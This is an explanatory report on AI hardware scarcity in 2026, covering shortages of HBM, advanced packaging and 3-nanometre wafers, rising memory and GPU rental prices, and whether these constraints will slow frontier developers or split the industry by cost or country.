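# Will scarce and costly hardware slow frontier AI or split the industry?

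## What does it take to build frontier AI, and what would count as slowing or splitting?

Frontier AI means the most capable AI models of the day. Five companies build most of them: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). They need very large numbers of specialised chips, whose computing power the industry calls "compute". Anthropic wrote in the prospectus for its stock-market listing that its work depends on "our access to enormous and increasing quantities of specialized compute" (quoted in Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*).

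In 2026, AI chips, the memory inside them and the electricity that runs them are all in short supply or rising in price. Some observers expect this to slow frontier developers. Some expect it to split the industry into groups of companies with different hardware, costs and models. Either could happen without the other, and evidence for one often doesn't support the other.

### From wafer to data centre

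An AI chip starts as a wafer, a disc of silicon on which a factory prints circuits. The finest patterns require extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon design AI chips but rely on other manufacturers, mainly Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), to make them. TSMC makes roughly 90 percent of the world's most advanced chips, according to *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Each finished wafer yields multiple logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the calculating.

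A logic die needs a fast supply of data, which comes from high-bandwidth memory (HBM). SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make HBM by stacking layers of DRAM, the standard working memory of computers and phones. Memory speed matters because a language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for every token the chip has to read the active parts of the model from memory again. In *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026–2030*, the computer scientist Satoshi Matsuoka (2026) therefore treats memory speed, rather than calculating speed, as the limit on how fast a chip can generate text.

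TSMC then joins logic and memory in a step called advanced packaging. Its process, CoWoS, sets the logic dies and the HBM stacks side by side on a thin silicon wiring layer. Conventional packaging cannot fit enough connections between the two, as Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) explains. (Epoch AI is a research nonprofit, and many of the public estimates of AI hardware are its work.)

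Running an AI chip takes more power than the chip itself draws, because the server and data centre around it also use electricity. An Nvidia H100, a widely used chip from 2023, draws 700 watts. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) puts its share of a server's power at 1,275 watts, and other computing equipment in the data centre brings that to about 1,450. Cooling and electrical losses multiply this figure by 1.1 to 1.7, so the site needs roughly 1.6 to 2.5 kilowatts for every H100. A gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. A new chip factory takes two to four years, and sometimes longer, according to CNAS.

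OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all of their hardware from cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle, several of which build competing models. Anthropic warns investors in its prospectus that these suppliers could "prioritize their own compute needs".

A chip can't be used until every one of these links is in place, so the scarcest link limits the pace. In 2024 and 2025, that was most often electricity. According to CNAS, it is now chip production, which manufacturers need years to expand.

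### Counting compute

AI chips differ so much in speed that counting them means little. Epoch AI converts them into H100-equivalents by dividing the number of 8-bit operations a chip can theoretically perform each second by the H100's figure, 1,979 trillion. Companies more often talk in gigawatts. A gigawatt of compute is the quantity of chips and supporting equipment that one gigawatt of electric power can run, which depends on the chips. By Epoch AI's figures, a gigawatt runs about 690,000 H100s, or enough of Nvidia's newer GB200 chips to equal 1.2 million H100s.

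OpenAI has disclosed that it used 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) translates these into 103,000, then 386,000, then about 1.74 million H100-equivalents, and sets the other developers beside them:

| Developer | H100-equivalents in use, December 2025 | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
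| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

These numbers are rough. Outsiders cannot see how Google and Meta divide their chips between the frontier lab, cloud customers and advertising systems, and the estimate for Anthropic relies on a memo that OpenAI, a rival, wrote about it for OpenAI's own investors. The unit also ignores memory. Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity for running AI agents had grown 4.6-fold while 8-bit compute grew only 2.6-fold.

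### Three uses that compete for the same chips

The most familiar use of compute is the training run that produces a model. Epoch AI estimates that the largest on record, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, took about 940 septillion calculations (9.4 × 10²⁶), a figure Our World in Data charted in December 2026. OpenAI's fleet of chips at the end of 2025 could do that many calculations in about three days at full rated speed, though real training reaches only a fraction of that speed.

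Research and development (R&D) takes far more compute than the final training run. Before that run, developers test ideas at small scale, generate artificial training data and train models that they never release. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024, of which 9.6 percent went to final training runs. They put the share at 12.3 percent and 22.6 percent for two Chinese developers, Z.ai and MiniMax. Three companies are a small sample, and the figures measure dollars rather than calculations, but final runs accounted for a minority of spending at all three, even though the companies differ greatly in size.

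The third use is inference, which means running a finished model to answer users or carry out tasks. OpenAI divided its 2025 compute about evenly between inference and R&D. Anthropic devotes a larger share to R&D. Epoch AI estimated from press reports that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on R&D compute and $2.7 billion on inference in 2025. The company's own filing shows compute costs of $8.9 billion for the first half of 2026, less than a third of which went to serving customers (Downing, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*).

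A developer that cannot get enough chips has to take compute from one use to supply another. CNAS lists the choices as tighter limits on customers, higher prices, less research, smaller models or a worse product. By April 2026, according to Tech Brew's *The great compute crunch* (2026), OpenAI had dropped its video model Sora, partly to free compute, and Anthropic was metering use during peak weekday hours. Cutting inference reduces the revenue that pays for everything else. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic took in $11.6 billion and spent $5.6 billion on compute. When a cloud company runs a developer's model for its own customers, the developer may also be unable to move those chips to research.

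### Why more compute has tended to give better models

Extra compute improves models in several ways. Developers can train larger models for longer, which makes them more capable. They can also run more experiments to find better methods, which let them get more out of later compute. Finally, a finished model does better on hard problems when it can run longer on each answer, so developers can to some extent substitute inference compute for training compute, and vice versa. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* analyzes this tradeoff.

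Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, tested the first route. They measured capability by time horizon, a metric from the evaluation organisation METR. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. They studied two model families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, each made up of models that differ in size but share the same training methods. Over about four orders of magnitude of training compute, multiplying compute by a given factor went with multiplying time horizon by a roughly constant factor. A single slope for both families explained about 91 percent of the variation that remained after allowing for differences between models and benchmarks.

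The line flattened somewhat at the top, and the researchers acknowledge that two families are limited evidence. But if the pattern holds, steady progress requires compute to keep multiplying. Adding the same number of chips each year would bring smaller and smaller gains.

### What would count as slowing

Slowing can mean that the leading developers' compute grows at a lower rate than before, even if they add more compute each year. OpenAI's fleet roughly quadrupled in 2025, gaining about 1.4 million H100-equivalents. If it only doubled in 2026, it would gain 1.7 million, which would be a sharp slowdown despite the larger gain.

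Spending and total world compute can both mislead as substitutes for this measure. Spending figures are easier to find, and *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts the growth in OpenAI's spending at threefold. But when chips get more expensive, spending rises faster than the number of chips it buys. World totals can mislead because the five developers in the table used only about 6 million of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute (yet)* gives for the whole world. Those developers could therefore keep growing for a while in a stagnant market by taking chips from everybody else.

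Slowing can also mean that capability improves less quickly. This can be measured by time horizon or by the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models (models that work through a problem at length before answering) appeared. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 holds the record at 174, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. A lasting fall below that yearly rate, rather than one disappointing release, would count as a slowdown in capability. It would be evidence of a hardware limit only if growth in compute had weakened first, since researchers can also run short of ideas.

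Slower growth in compute may not affect models immediately. Epoch AI assumes that chips take between half a quarter and two quarters to go from sale to operation, and Denain and Wu allow another quarter between spending on research and releasing a model. Developers can also protect their flagship models for a time. If final training runs take a tenth of R&D spending, a company could double spending on them by cutting the rest of R&D by a ninth, though it would make fewer discoveries later. Better methods can also make up for a shortfall in compute. OpenAI's GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won’t*.

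How long such a reprieve could last is a matter of dispute. In the model that Whitfill and his co-authors built, it is short. They write time horizon as a function of A × C, where C is training compute and A is the quality of the methods, and they assume that methods improve only through experiments, which use compute E:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here λ sets how much extra experiments help, and β sets how quickly good ideas become harder to find. After an adjustment period estimated to last months, A grows at λ/β times the growth rate of E. If a developer's compute growth halves, its methods, training compute and time horizon then all grow half as fast. Under OpenAI's 2025 projections, in which spending growth slows after about 2028, the modeled arrival of AI that can complete month-long tasks with a 50% success rate moves from 2029 to 2033.

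The result depends on leaving researchers out of the calculation. If human or AI researchers can find better methods without a matching increase in experiments, the delay shrinks. The paper states that this assumption rules out a "software-only singularity", in which AI speeds up its own improvement on existing hardware.

### What would count as splitting

A split by money would leave an expensive frontier that few can afford to build or use, and a cheaper second tier for everyone else. Matsuoka calls these the luxury tier and the mass tier. He projects that the cost of a frontier training run will rise from about $1.5 billion in 2026 to between $18 billion and $38 billion by 2030, while the cost of reproducing the *previous* frontier falls towards $5 million. The gap between these costs may not indicate a split, because copying last year's model could become thousands of times cheaper than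 building this year's while the copy stayed exactly one year behind. Stronger evidence would be cheap or open-weight models (those that anyone can download and run) taking longer to match a frontier model, together with frontier prices holding up while the prices of older capabilities collapse.

A split by country would mean that American-led and Chinese developers run on separate hardware, each with its own chips, memory and software. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72 percent of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China, but that imbalance is not a split, because a country can be short of chips and still use the same ones as its rival. Evidence of a split would be a rising share of Chinese training and inference on Chinese-designed chips with Chinese-made memory, and software that no longer moves easily between the two countries' hardware.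 Smuggling is evidence against a split, since it shows that buyers still go to some trouble to get foreign hardware. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, cites trade data suggesting that $3 billion of chips reached China illicitly through Malaysia.

A split in the industry can also prevent a slowdown at the frontier. If the richest developers outbid everyone else for scarce chips, they may keep their own pace while other developers fall further behind.

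CNAS says chip production will be a significant bottleneck on AI progress in 2026 and potentially for years afterwards. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* expects compute to keep growing through 2030. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced time horizons, expects limits on compute to slow progress somewhat, with better methods making up part of the loss.

Matsuoka expects the gap between the two tiers split by money to widen, whereas Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* says that anything the frontier can do will probably be widely available in less than a year. Those who expect countries to use separate hardware cite China's efforts to build its own memory, chips and open models, while those who doubt it cite how much China still depends on foreign supply. Matsuoka gives a scenario he calls "Geopolitical Bifurcation" a 12 percent chance.

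## Which chip components are scarce, and why can factories not catch up quickly?

Advanced packaging was the scarcest part of AI chip production in late 2024 and early 2025, and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) took its place later in 2025. In 2026 HBM remained scarce, and chip designers also ran short of wafers from TSMC's 3-nanometre production lines. (Names such as "3-nanometre" mark generations of manufacturing, and smaller numbers mean newer processes with finer patterns.)

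### From packaging to memory

TSMC eased the packaging shortage by expanding quickly. Industry estimates used by Epoch AI put its capacity at 13,000 to 16,000 CoWoS wafers a month at the end of 2023 and 65,000 to 75,000 two years later. Chip designers could also turn to other suppliers. In *The Great AI Silicon Shortage*, an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, Chiam, Xie and Wang (2026) report that Nvidia went to the packaging company Amkor for chips bound for China, and that Google and Amazon are starting to use a rival process from Intel. In March 2026 they called packaging "tight but easing", but it could still hold back a single company. According to CNAS, analysts cut their forecast of Google's 2026 chip production from four million to three million, reportedly because of packaging.

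As the packaging shortage eased, HBM ran short. Designers were putting far more memory on each chip. Nvidia's B300 carries 288 gigabytes, about twice the H200's 141. Epoch AI estimates that by the second half of 2025, Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon were using nearly all the world's HBM. Their share would have risen even without growth in their demand, because new American export controls shut out China, which had been a major buyer. Samsung alone shipped about 7 million HBM stacks to Chinese customers in December 2024, before the controls closed that market.

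The best evidence that packaging and memory limited AI chip production in 2025 more than logic did comes from Epoch AI's study of these components. Companies don't publish how many AI chips they make, so Epoch AI divided each designer's AI chip revenue by an estimated average price. For Nvidia and AMD, it added the chips and parts they held in stock. It then converted chips into components, using the size of each die, the memory on each chip and the share of dies and packages that work, and compared the totals with world supply. Factories make a logic die about 16 weeks before the finished chip ships and package it about 8 weeks before, so Epoch AI compared 2025's chips with components made correspondingly earlier.

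| Component | World supply for 2025's chips | Basis of the supply estimate | Share used by the four designers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced logic (3 to 5 nm) | 3.2–3.5 million wafers | TSMC's revenue divided by wafer prices, scaled up for other makers | about 12% |
| HBM | $31.6 billion | Micron's estimates of the market's size | over 90% |
| CoWoS packaging | 580,000–625,000 wafers | Analysts' estimates of monthly capacity | over 90% |

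These shares show how much AI chip production could grow at other buyers' expense. If AI chips use a share *s* of a component whose total output is fixed, taking the rest can multiply AI chip production by at most 1/*s*. In 2025 that limit was about eight for logic but 1.1 or less for HBM and packaging, so almost all further growth had to come from new HBM and packaging capacity.

A high share doesn't prove scarcity by itself, because AI chips are almost the only use for HBM and CoWoS, and these four companies would take most of both even in a glut. Epoch AI's reading is convincing because other evidence supports it. All three HBM makers had effectively sold out, while TSMC was running its 3-nanometre lines at only about 70 percent of capacity in early 2025, according to CNAS.

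The estimates are uncertain because sales figures don't show the mix of chips sold, especially when a designer is moving from one generation to the next, and because TSMC doesn't disclose its packaging capacity. For Google and Amazon, the study also leaves out parts in stock, so it probably understates what they used. To account for the uncertainty, Epoch AI drew each unknown from a range thousands of times. In about 5 percent of the draws in its published data, the four designers used more HBM in 2025 than the world produced. The same data gives somewhat different shares, with packaging at 80 to 85 percent after TSMC's expansion and logic at 11 percent. Neither those draws nor the different shares come close to erasing the gap between logic and the other two components. Estimates for single quarters are less certain than those for the whole year.

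### Why 3-nanometre wafers ran short in 2026

Logic became harder to supply when the main AI chips moved to the same production lines. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, Google's TPU v6 and Amazon's Trainium2 all used TSMC's older 4- and 5-nanometre processes. Their successors use 3-nanometre wafers, as do the processors and networking chips that go into the same servers. Chiam and colleagues estimate that AI takes just under 60 percent of TSMC's 3-nanometre output in 2026 and will take 86 percent in 2027. These figures aren't comparable with Epoch AI's 12 percent, which covers older processes too and counts only the AI chips themselves. By the same 1/*s* calculation, if AI buyers took all the remaining 3-nanometre output in 2027, their supply would rise by only 16 percent.

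TSMC is getting as much output as it can from its existing factories. It delays maintenance to run machines beyond their planned capacity, moves some production steps to other sites and converts 5-nanometre equipment to 3-nanometre work. It is also building several more 3-nanometre factories, a departure from its usual practice. C. C. Wei, its chairman and chief executive, said in April that TSMC does not normally add capacity for a process once it has reached its target, TrendForce reported.

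Forecasts now put the end of the shortage later. CNAS took Wei's remarks in April to mean that supply could meet demand in 2027, while TechSoda's *TSMC Q1 Earnings*, which covered the same call with investors, forecast three more tight years. By October the longer estimate looked more likely. TSMC said on its quarterly call that supply would be tighter in 2027 than in 2026, as 박 (2026) reported in *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"*. Customers were still raising their orders, and Wei said he could not tell whether the gap would widen or narrow, according to 郑 (2026) in *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产*.

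The memory shortage had not eased by December either. The market researcher IDC estimated that AI orders and supply agreements took up about half the available capacity for DRAM and NAND (the flash memory that stores data long-term). IDC expects relief only in the second half of 2028, according to *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more* (Gangwar, 2026). It is hard to say whether memory or logic is now the tighter limit. A chip designer that gets more wafers also needs more HBM, so relieving one shortage would quickly make the other the limit.

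### Why more HBM means less memory for everyone else

Memory makers cut HBM and ordinary DRAM from the same kind of wafer, but a gigabyte of HBM uses three to four times as much wafer area. One reason is that HBM moves data through thousands of tiny vertical connections, which take up space that an ordinary memory die would use for storage. Another is that HBM dies are stacked, and a fault in one layer can spoil the whole stack. If each layer bonded correctly 98 percent of the time, for example, 85 percent of 8-layer stacks would work but only 78 percent of 12-layer ones. Google and Amazon are moving from 8 layers to 12.

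Faster memory makes the problem worse. Nvidia wants each connection in HBM4, the newest generation, to carry about 11 gigabits a second, and memory makers have struggled to produce enough stacks that reach this speed. Chiam and colleagues estimate that making HBM takes roughly three times as many wafers as making ordinary DRAM, rising to nearly four times with HBM4 and more with its successor.

If a gigabyte of HBM takes three times as much wafer area as a gigabyte of ordinary DRAM, the memory on a single B300 uses area that could have produced about 860 gigabytes of ordinary DRAM, enough for 72 phones with 12 gigabytes each. IDC (2025) called the allocation of wafers between AI chips and consumer devices "a zero-sum game", which is nearly true in the short run. IDC expected DRAM supply to grow by 16 percent in 2026, below the historical norm, and Chiam and colleagues found that HBM was absorbing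 most of the new capacity. Manufacturers used to get more memory from each wafer by shrinking the storage cells, but CNAS notes that this progress has stalled over the past decade.

AI servers also need ordinary DRAM. Each central processor in Nvidia's newest server racks comes with 1,536 gigabytes, three times as much as in the previous generation. AI therefore leaves less memory for phones and PCs, because HBM production takes up wafers and AI servers use a larger share of the ordinary DRAM that is still made.

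Memory makers have had a clear incentive to favour HBM. *The United States’ Accelerating Memory Chip Crunch*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, describes SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron as all giving it priority. But the incentive weakened in 2026 as the shortage pushed up the price of ordinary DRAM. According to Chiam and colleagues, DRAM came to earn about as much as HBM sold under earlier contracts, or more. AI chip designers may have to pay above those contract prices to get memory makers to move more wafers to HBM.

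### Outbidding phone and PC makers

For several years AI companies could grow much faster than the factories that supplied them, because phones and PCs used most of the world's advanced logic and DRAM, and AI buyers could outbid their makers for production slots. The resulting shortages fell mainly on consumer electronics. Once AI uses most of the supply of a component, its share can grow only about as fast as total production, though better designs can also get more computing out of each wafer.

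Consumer electronics has shrunk a great deal already. Phone shipments fell by a record 22 percent in the third quarter of 2026, according to IDC's *Global Smartphone Shipments Drop Record High of 22% in Q3 2026* (2026). IDC's December forecasts, which Gangwar reports, are for further declines:

| | Change in 2026 | Change in 2027 | Units in 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smartphones | −14% | −12.6% | 953 million |
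| PCs | −13.9% | −11.2% | 227 million |

Phone shipments were 1.27 billion in 2025 and have not been below a billion since 2012. PC shipments would be the lowest since 2005. The outlook has worsened quickly. In February, IDC (2026) still expected phone shipments to grow 1.9 percent in 2027. IDC also does not expect PC sales to rebound if AI demand cools, according to *Think PC prices are bad now?* (Hunt, 2026).

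These declines free less memory for AI than their size suggests. Chiam and colleagues calculated that a 25 percent cut in consumer shipments would free about 7 percent of the world's DRAM, equal in gigabytes to nearly 80 percent of 2026 demand for HBM. But HBM needs three to four times as much wafer area per gigabyte as ordinary memory, so the same wafers would supply only 20 to 27 percent of that demand. A 10 percent cut would free 3 percent of DRAM, and the analysts think memory makers had already planned for a fall of 10 to 15 percent. IDC's figures for 2026 are within that range.

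The result is similar for logic wafers. Phone makers were due to use about 437,000 of TSMC's 3-nanometre wafers in 2026. If TSMC moved a quarter of them to AI, it could make about 700,000 more of Nvidia's Rubin chips or 1.5 million more of Google's TPU v7. Those chips would still need HBM and packaging.

The buyers who remain are also harder to outbid. IDC expects shipments of phones under $200 to fall from 533 million in 2025 to about 180 million in 2027, but it expects iPhone shipments to drop only 2.8 percent in 2027. According to CNAS, TSMC reserves some capacity for Apple and other customers with a long record of steady orders, even where AI companies would pay more. Other capacity is unavailable at any price because it is committed under long contracts. Many phone makers are moving to TSMC's newer 2-nanometre process, which frees some 3-nanometre wafers, but customers have already booked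 the 2-nanometre lines through 2028.

### Why manufacturers were slow to build

Most of the capacity available in 2026 depends on decisions manufacturers made several years earlier. A chip factory needs clean rooms, which are kept almost free of dust because one speck can ruin a chip. These rooms take years to build, and equipment can go in only afterwards. Wei said in January that TSMC's spending in 2026 would add almost nothing to that year's output and only a little to 2027's. *TSMC Risk*, from the technology business newsletter Stratechery, quotes him as saying he was "looking for 2028-2029 supply".

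Investment in 2023 and 2024 mattered most for today's supply. TSMC and the large memory makers invested less in both years than in 2022, even though ChatGPT had appeared in November 2022 and AI companies were buying more chips. TSMC's capital expenditure did not pass its earlier peak until 2025, when it rose 37 percent to $41 billion.

Chipmakers had recent reasons to be cautious about expanding. Early in the pandemic, carmakers and electronics companies cancelled chip orders because they expected a slump. When demand returned, factories had given their production slots to other customers, and a shortage of cheap chips cost the car industry an estimated $210 billion in 2021. Buyers responded by placing duplicate orders. Chipmakers expanded to meet them, then found that much of the demand did not exist.

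High prices encourage all memory makers to build factories at once, and the new factories often open together after demand has cooled. The resulting gluts bankrupted one company after another, and three producers now dominate an industry that had more than 20 significant ones in the 1990s. Those three were losing money on memory in 2023 and 2024 and cut investment in new factories. Micron's two plants under construction in Idaho will open in 2027 at the earliest, according to CSIS, and SK Hynix's new plants are unlikely to ease the shortage before the end of that year.

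TSMC faces the same danger on a larger scale. When an analyst asked Wei in January whether AI demand was real, he answered, "I'm also very nervous about it." TSMC planned to invest $52 billion to $56 billion that year, and Wei said that if it did so carelessly, "that will be a big disaster to TSMC for sure".

Stratechery agrees that TSMC's caution is rational but argues that it transfers the risk to other companies. Nearly all of a chip manufacturer's costs are for factories and equipment, so its costs barely fall when orders do. If TSMC builds too little, it gives up some sales, but the cloud companies that need the chips could lose hundreds of billions of dollars in revenue, a loss that is harder to see than an empty factory. Stratechery calls TSMC a "brake" on the AI buildout and thinks only competition would make it invest more. The obvious rivals, Samsung and Intel, need large customers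 to justify expanding. But a chip designer can spend years getting a chip to work on a new process that may turn out worse than TSMC's.

The criticism explains the shortage well, since the low investment of 2023 and 2024 is documented. It is less clear that TSMC should have believed its customers. In November 2025 Wei said demand was about three times what TSMC could produce, but buyers who expect to receive only part of an order have good reason to ask for more than they need. According to 张's *台积电法说会*, which transcribes part of the October call, TSMC has since sent its own teams to check the construction and power supply of American data centres, and concluded that demand still exceeded supply. By then TSMC planned to invest $60 billion to $64 billion in 2026.

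That money is going into nearly 20 factories under construction. New 3-nanometre plants should start volume production in Taiwan in the first half of 2027, in Arizona in the third quarter of 2027, and in Japan and at another site in Taiwan in 2028. TSMC also expects to more than double its annual 2-nanometre capacity in 2027, whereas its total capacity, including older processes, has historically grown by less than 10 percent a year. A shortage of chipmaking equipment could slow this expansion. Wei said in June that machines for making advanced chips were in short supply because equipment makers could not get enough components (Wang, 2026, *TSMC says AI demand affecting supply*).

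Customers have started to take on some of the risk that manufacturers have avoided. According to Epoch AI, large buyers have reportedly offered to pay for new production lines at SK Hynix, including ASML's EUV machines. Tesla and SpaceX have started a chip factory project, Terafab. Terafab might have become the kind of competitor Stratechery wants, but TSMC is discussing whether it could use the factory's capacity itself. Wei told investors in October that several arrangements were possible, as long as TSMC ran the factory.

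## How far have prices risen, and will they stay high?

DRAM cost about 4.5 times as much in the third quarter of 2026 as it had a year earlier. TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets as demand for AI data centers drives 369% year-over-year* cites an estimate by the market researcher Counterpoint that DRAM revenue for the quarter, including HBM, rose 369 percent to just under $200 billion. Shipments, measured in bits, rose about 4 percent. Dividing the growth in revenue by the growth in shipments (4.69 ÷ 1.04) gives the roughly 4.5-fold rise in average price per bit.

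| | Earlier price | Later price | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| All DRAM, average per gigabit | $0.42 (Q3 2025, implied) | $1.90 (Q3 2026) | 4.5 |
| 16-gigabit DDR5 chip, contract price | $8.70 (October 2025) | $48 (September 2026) | 5.5 |
| HBM4, per gigabit | about $2 (2026, implied) | $3–5.50 (2027, forecast) | 1.7–2.4 |
| Nvidia H100, hourly rent on a one-year contract | $1.45–1.95 (October 2025) | $2.10–2.70 (April 2026) | 1.4 |

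DDR5 is the current standard for PC and server memory. A gigabyte is eight gigabits, so $1.90 per gigabit is about $15 per gigabyte. In the last memory boom, server modules peaked at about $1 per gigabit in 2018.

The price of ordinary DRAM, which is used in the servers around AI chips, rose before the price of HBM, the memory inside the chips. Evertiq's *Memory to account for 68% of cloud giant CapEx by 2027* (2026) gives figures from TrendForce, a Taiwanese market researcher, for the contract prices that cloud companies pay. Server DRAM rose 64 percent in the second half of 2025, and TrendForce projected a further 270 percent rise in 2026, which would bring it to about six times its mid-2025 price. TrendForce expected the price of HBM4 to stay flat in 2026, but it expects HBM contracts to cost 70 to 140 percent more in 2027.

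GPU rents have risen less than memory prices. An H100 already in a data centre contains memory bought years ago, so its rent depends on demand and the cost of a replacement. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* attributes the jump in rents in early 2026 to Anthropic's growth, the popularity of open models and newly funded AI companies looking for chips. Much of that jump did not show up in posted prices. In SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*, the H100 index was $2.84 an hour in October 2025 and $2.80 in March 2026, although on-demand H100s had sold out in February.

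*Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (Sarı, 2026) gives more recent figures, based on the posted prices of 75 providers. The median price for chips released since 2024 rose from $2.12 an hour in October 2024 to $5.45 in November 2026, partly because the group now includes Nvidia's B300, which was not on sale in 2024. The median for chips released from 2020 to 2023, including the H100, rose from $1.35 to $1.60. This smaller increase is more surprising because computing hardware normally gets cheaper as it ages.

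### How much of the bill is memory?

Estimates of memory's share of AI spending run from about 30 percent to more than 60 percent, largely because they use different totals. Epoch AI divides spending on high-bandwidth memory (HBM) by the cost of all the components in AI chips from Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon. By this measure, HBM's share rose from 52 percent in early 2024 to 63 percent at the end of 2025. The later figure could be between 54 and 73 percent, allowing for uncertainty in every component's cost at once. HBM spending grew from roughly $12 billion in 2024 to $32 billion in 2025, according to Somala's *Memory has grown to nearly two-thirds of AI chip component costs*. Epoch AI's total leaves out the chip designer's profit, which is a large part of what customers pay, and everything in the data centre outside the chip.

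SemiAnalysis measures memory spending as a share of the total capital expenditure (capex) of the hyperscalers, the companies that run the largest cloud data centres. That total includes land, buildings and power equipment. Tom's Hardware's *Memory will consume 30% of hyperscaler AI data center spending this year* (2026) reports that memory's share was about 8 percent in 2023 and 2024 and will be about 30 percent in 2026.

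TrendForce also calculates shares of total capex, and its figures are far higher. It puts DRAM and NAND together at 47 percent of the major cloud companies' capex for 2026 and 68 percent for 2027 (TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar; DRAM and NAND Flash to Account for 68%* (2026)).

Different price assumptions might explain the gap between 30 and 47 percent, but different denominators can't. SemiAnalysis expected DRAM prices to more than double in 2026, whereas TrendForce, writing in August after two more quarters of steep price rises, expected server DRAM prices to nearly quadruple. Discounts may matter too. SemiAnalysis found that Nvidia pays much less for DRAM than the hyperscalers do, according to DigitalToday, so market prices overstate the cost of memory that reaches a cloud company inside Nvidia's systems. Other estimates are closer to SemiAnalysis's. The bank MUFG put memory's share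 at about a third in May (*Chart of the Day*, 2026), and the consultancy Deloitte expects memory to make up roughly 30 percent of data-centre investment in 2026 and 36 percent in 2027 (*Why memory chip crunch is greater than expected*).

### What happens to the cost of compute when memory doubles in price?

If memory makes up a share *s* of a total cost and its price is multiplied by *m*, the total is multiplied by 1 + *s*(*m* − 1). If memory's price doubles, the total rises by memory's share.

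| Memory's share of | Share | Rise in total if memory doubles | What the old budget then buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI chip components (late 2025) | 63% | 63% | 61% |
| Hyperscaler capex, lower estimate (2026) | 30% | 30% | 77% |
| Cloud companies' capex, higher estimate (2026) | 47% | 47% | 68% |

The price of a chip can rise by a much smaller percentage than the cost of its components. Suppose a chip sells for $40,000 and has 288 gigabytes of HBM, the same amount as Nvidia's B300. At $2 per gigabit, the memory costs about $4,600. If that is 63 percent of the component cost, the components cost $7,300 in total. If HBM doubles to $4 per gigabit, as Counterpoint expects for HBM4, the total rises to $11,900. If the designer passes on only the extra $4,600, the chip's price rises by 12 percent. If it keeps the same percentage markup, the price rises by 63 percent, to about $65,000.

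Which of these happens depends on the chip designer's bargaining power. TrendForce thinks more expensive memory gives Nvidia a stronger justification for raising prices. SemiAnalysis considers AMD more exposed than Nvidia because AMD doesn't get the same preferential memory prices.

If a $10 billion data centre includes $3 billion of memory, a doubling of memory prices raises its cost to $13 billion. With TrendForce's figure for memory's share of the cost in 2026, the total would be $14.7 billion. Somala notes that Microsoft attributed about $25 billion of its $190 billion capex outlook for fiscal 2026 to higher component prices, so the same equipment cost roughly 15 percent more than it otherwise would have.

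These increases work against rapid gains in the computing performance a dollar buys. Epoch AI finds that performance per dollar spent on AI chips has risen about 49 percent a year since 2023, after inflation. If whole data centres improved at the same rate, a doubling of memory prices would cut that year's gain to about 15 percent using the 30 percent share (1.49 ÷ 1.30), and to almost nothing using the 47 percent share. The comparison is rough because Epoch AI's trend covers only chips and already reflects some of the rise in HBM costs. The gains were also uneven. Performance per dollar barely changed until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

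If the price of memory doubles and then stays there, a developer loses most of one year's improvement, and the trend then resumes from a lower level. Growth in compute would stay slow only if memory kept getting more expensive every year.

### Would TrendForce's forecast mean less new compute?

TrendForce expects cloud companies' capex to grow 50 percent in 2027. For every $100 they spend in 2026, $47 goes to memory and $53 to everything else. In 2027 that $100 becomes $150, of which 68 percent, or $102, goes to memory and $48 to everything else. The companies would therefore spend about 9 percent less on logic dies, networking, buildings, power equipment and chip designers' profits.

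| 2026 capex = 100 | Memory, 2026 | Everything else, 2026 | Memory, 2027 | Everything else, 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrendForce's shares | 47 | 53 | 102 | 48 |
| Deloitte's shares, same capex growth | 30 | 70 | 54 | 96 |

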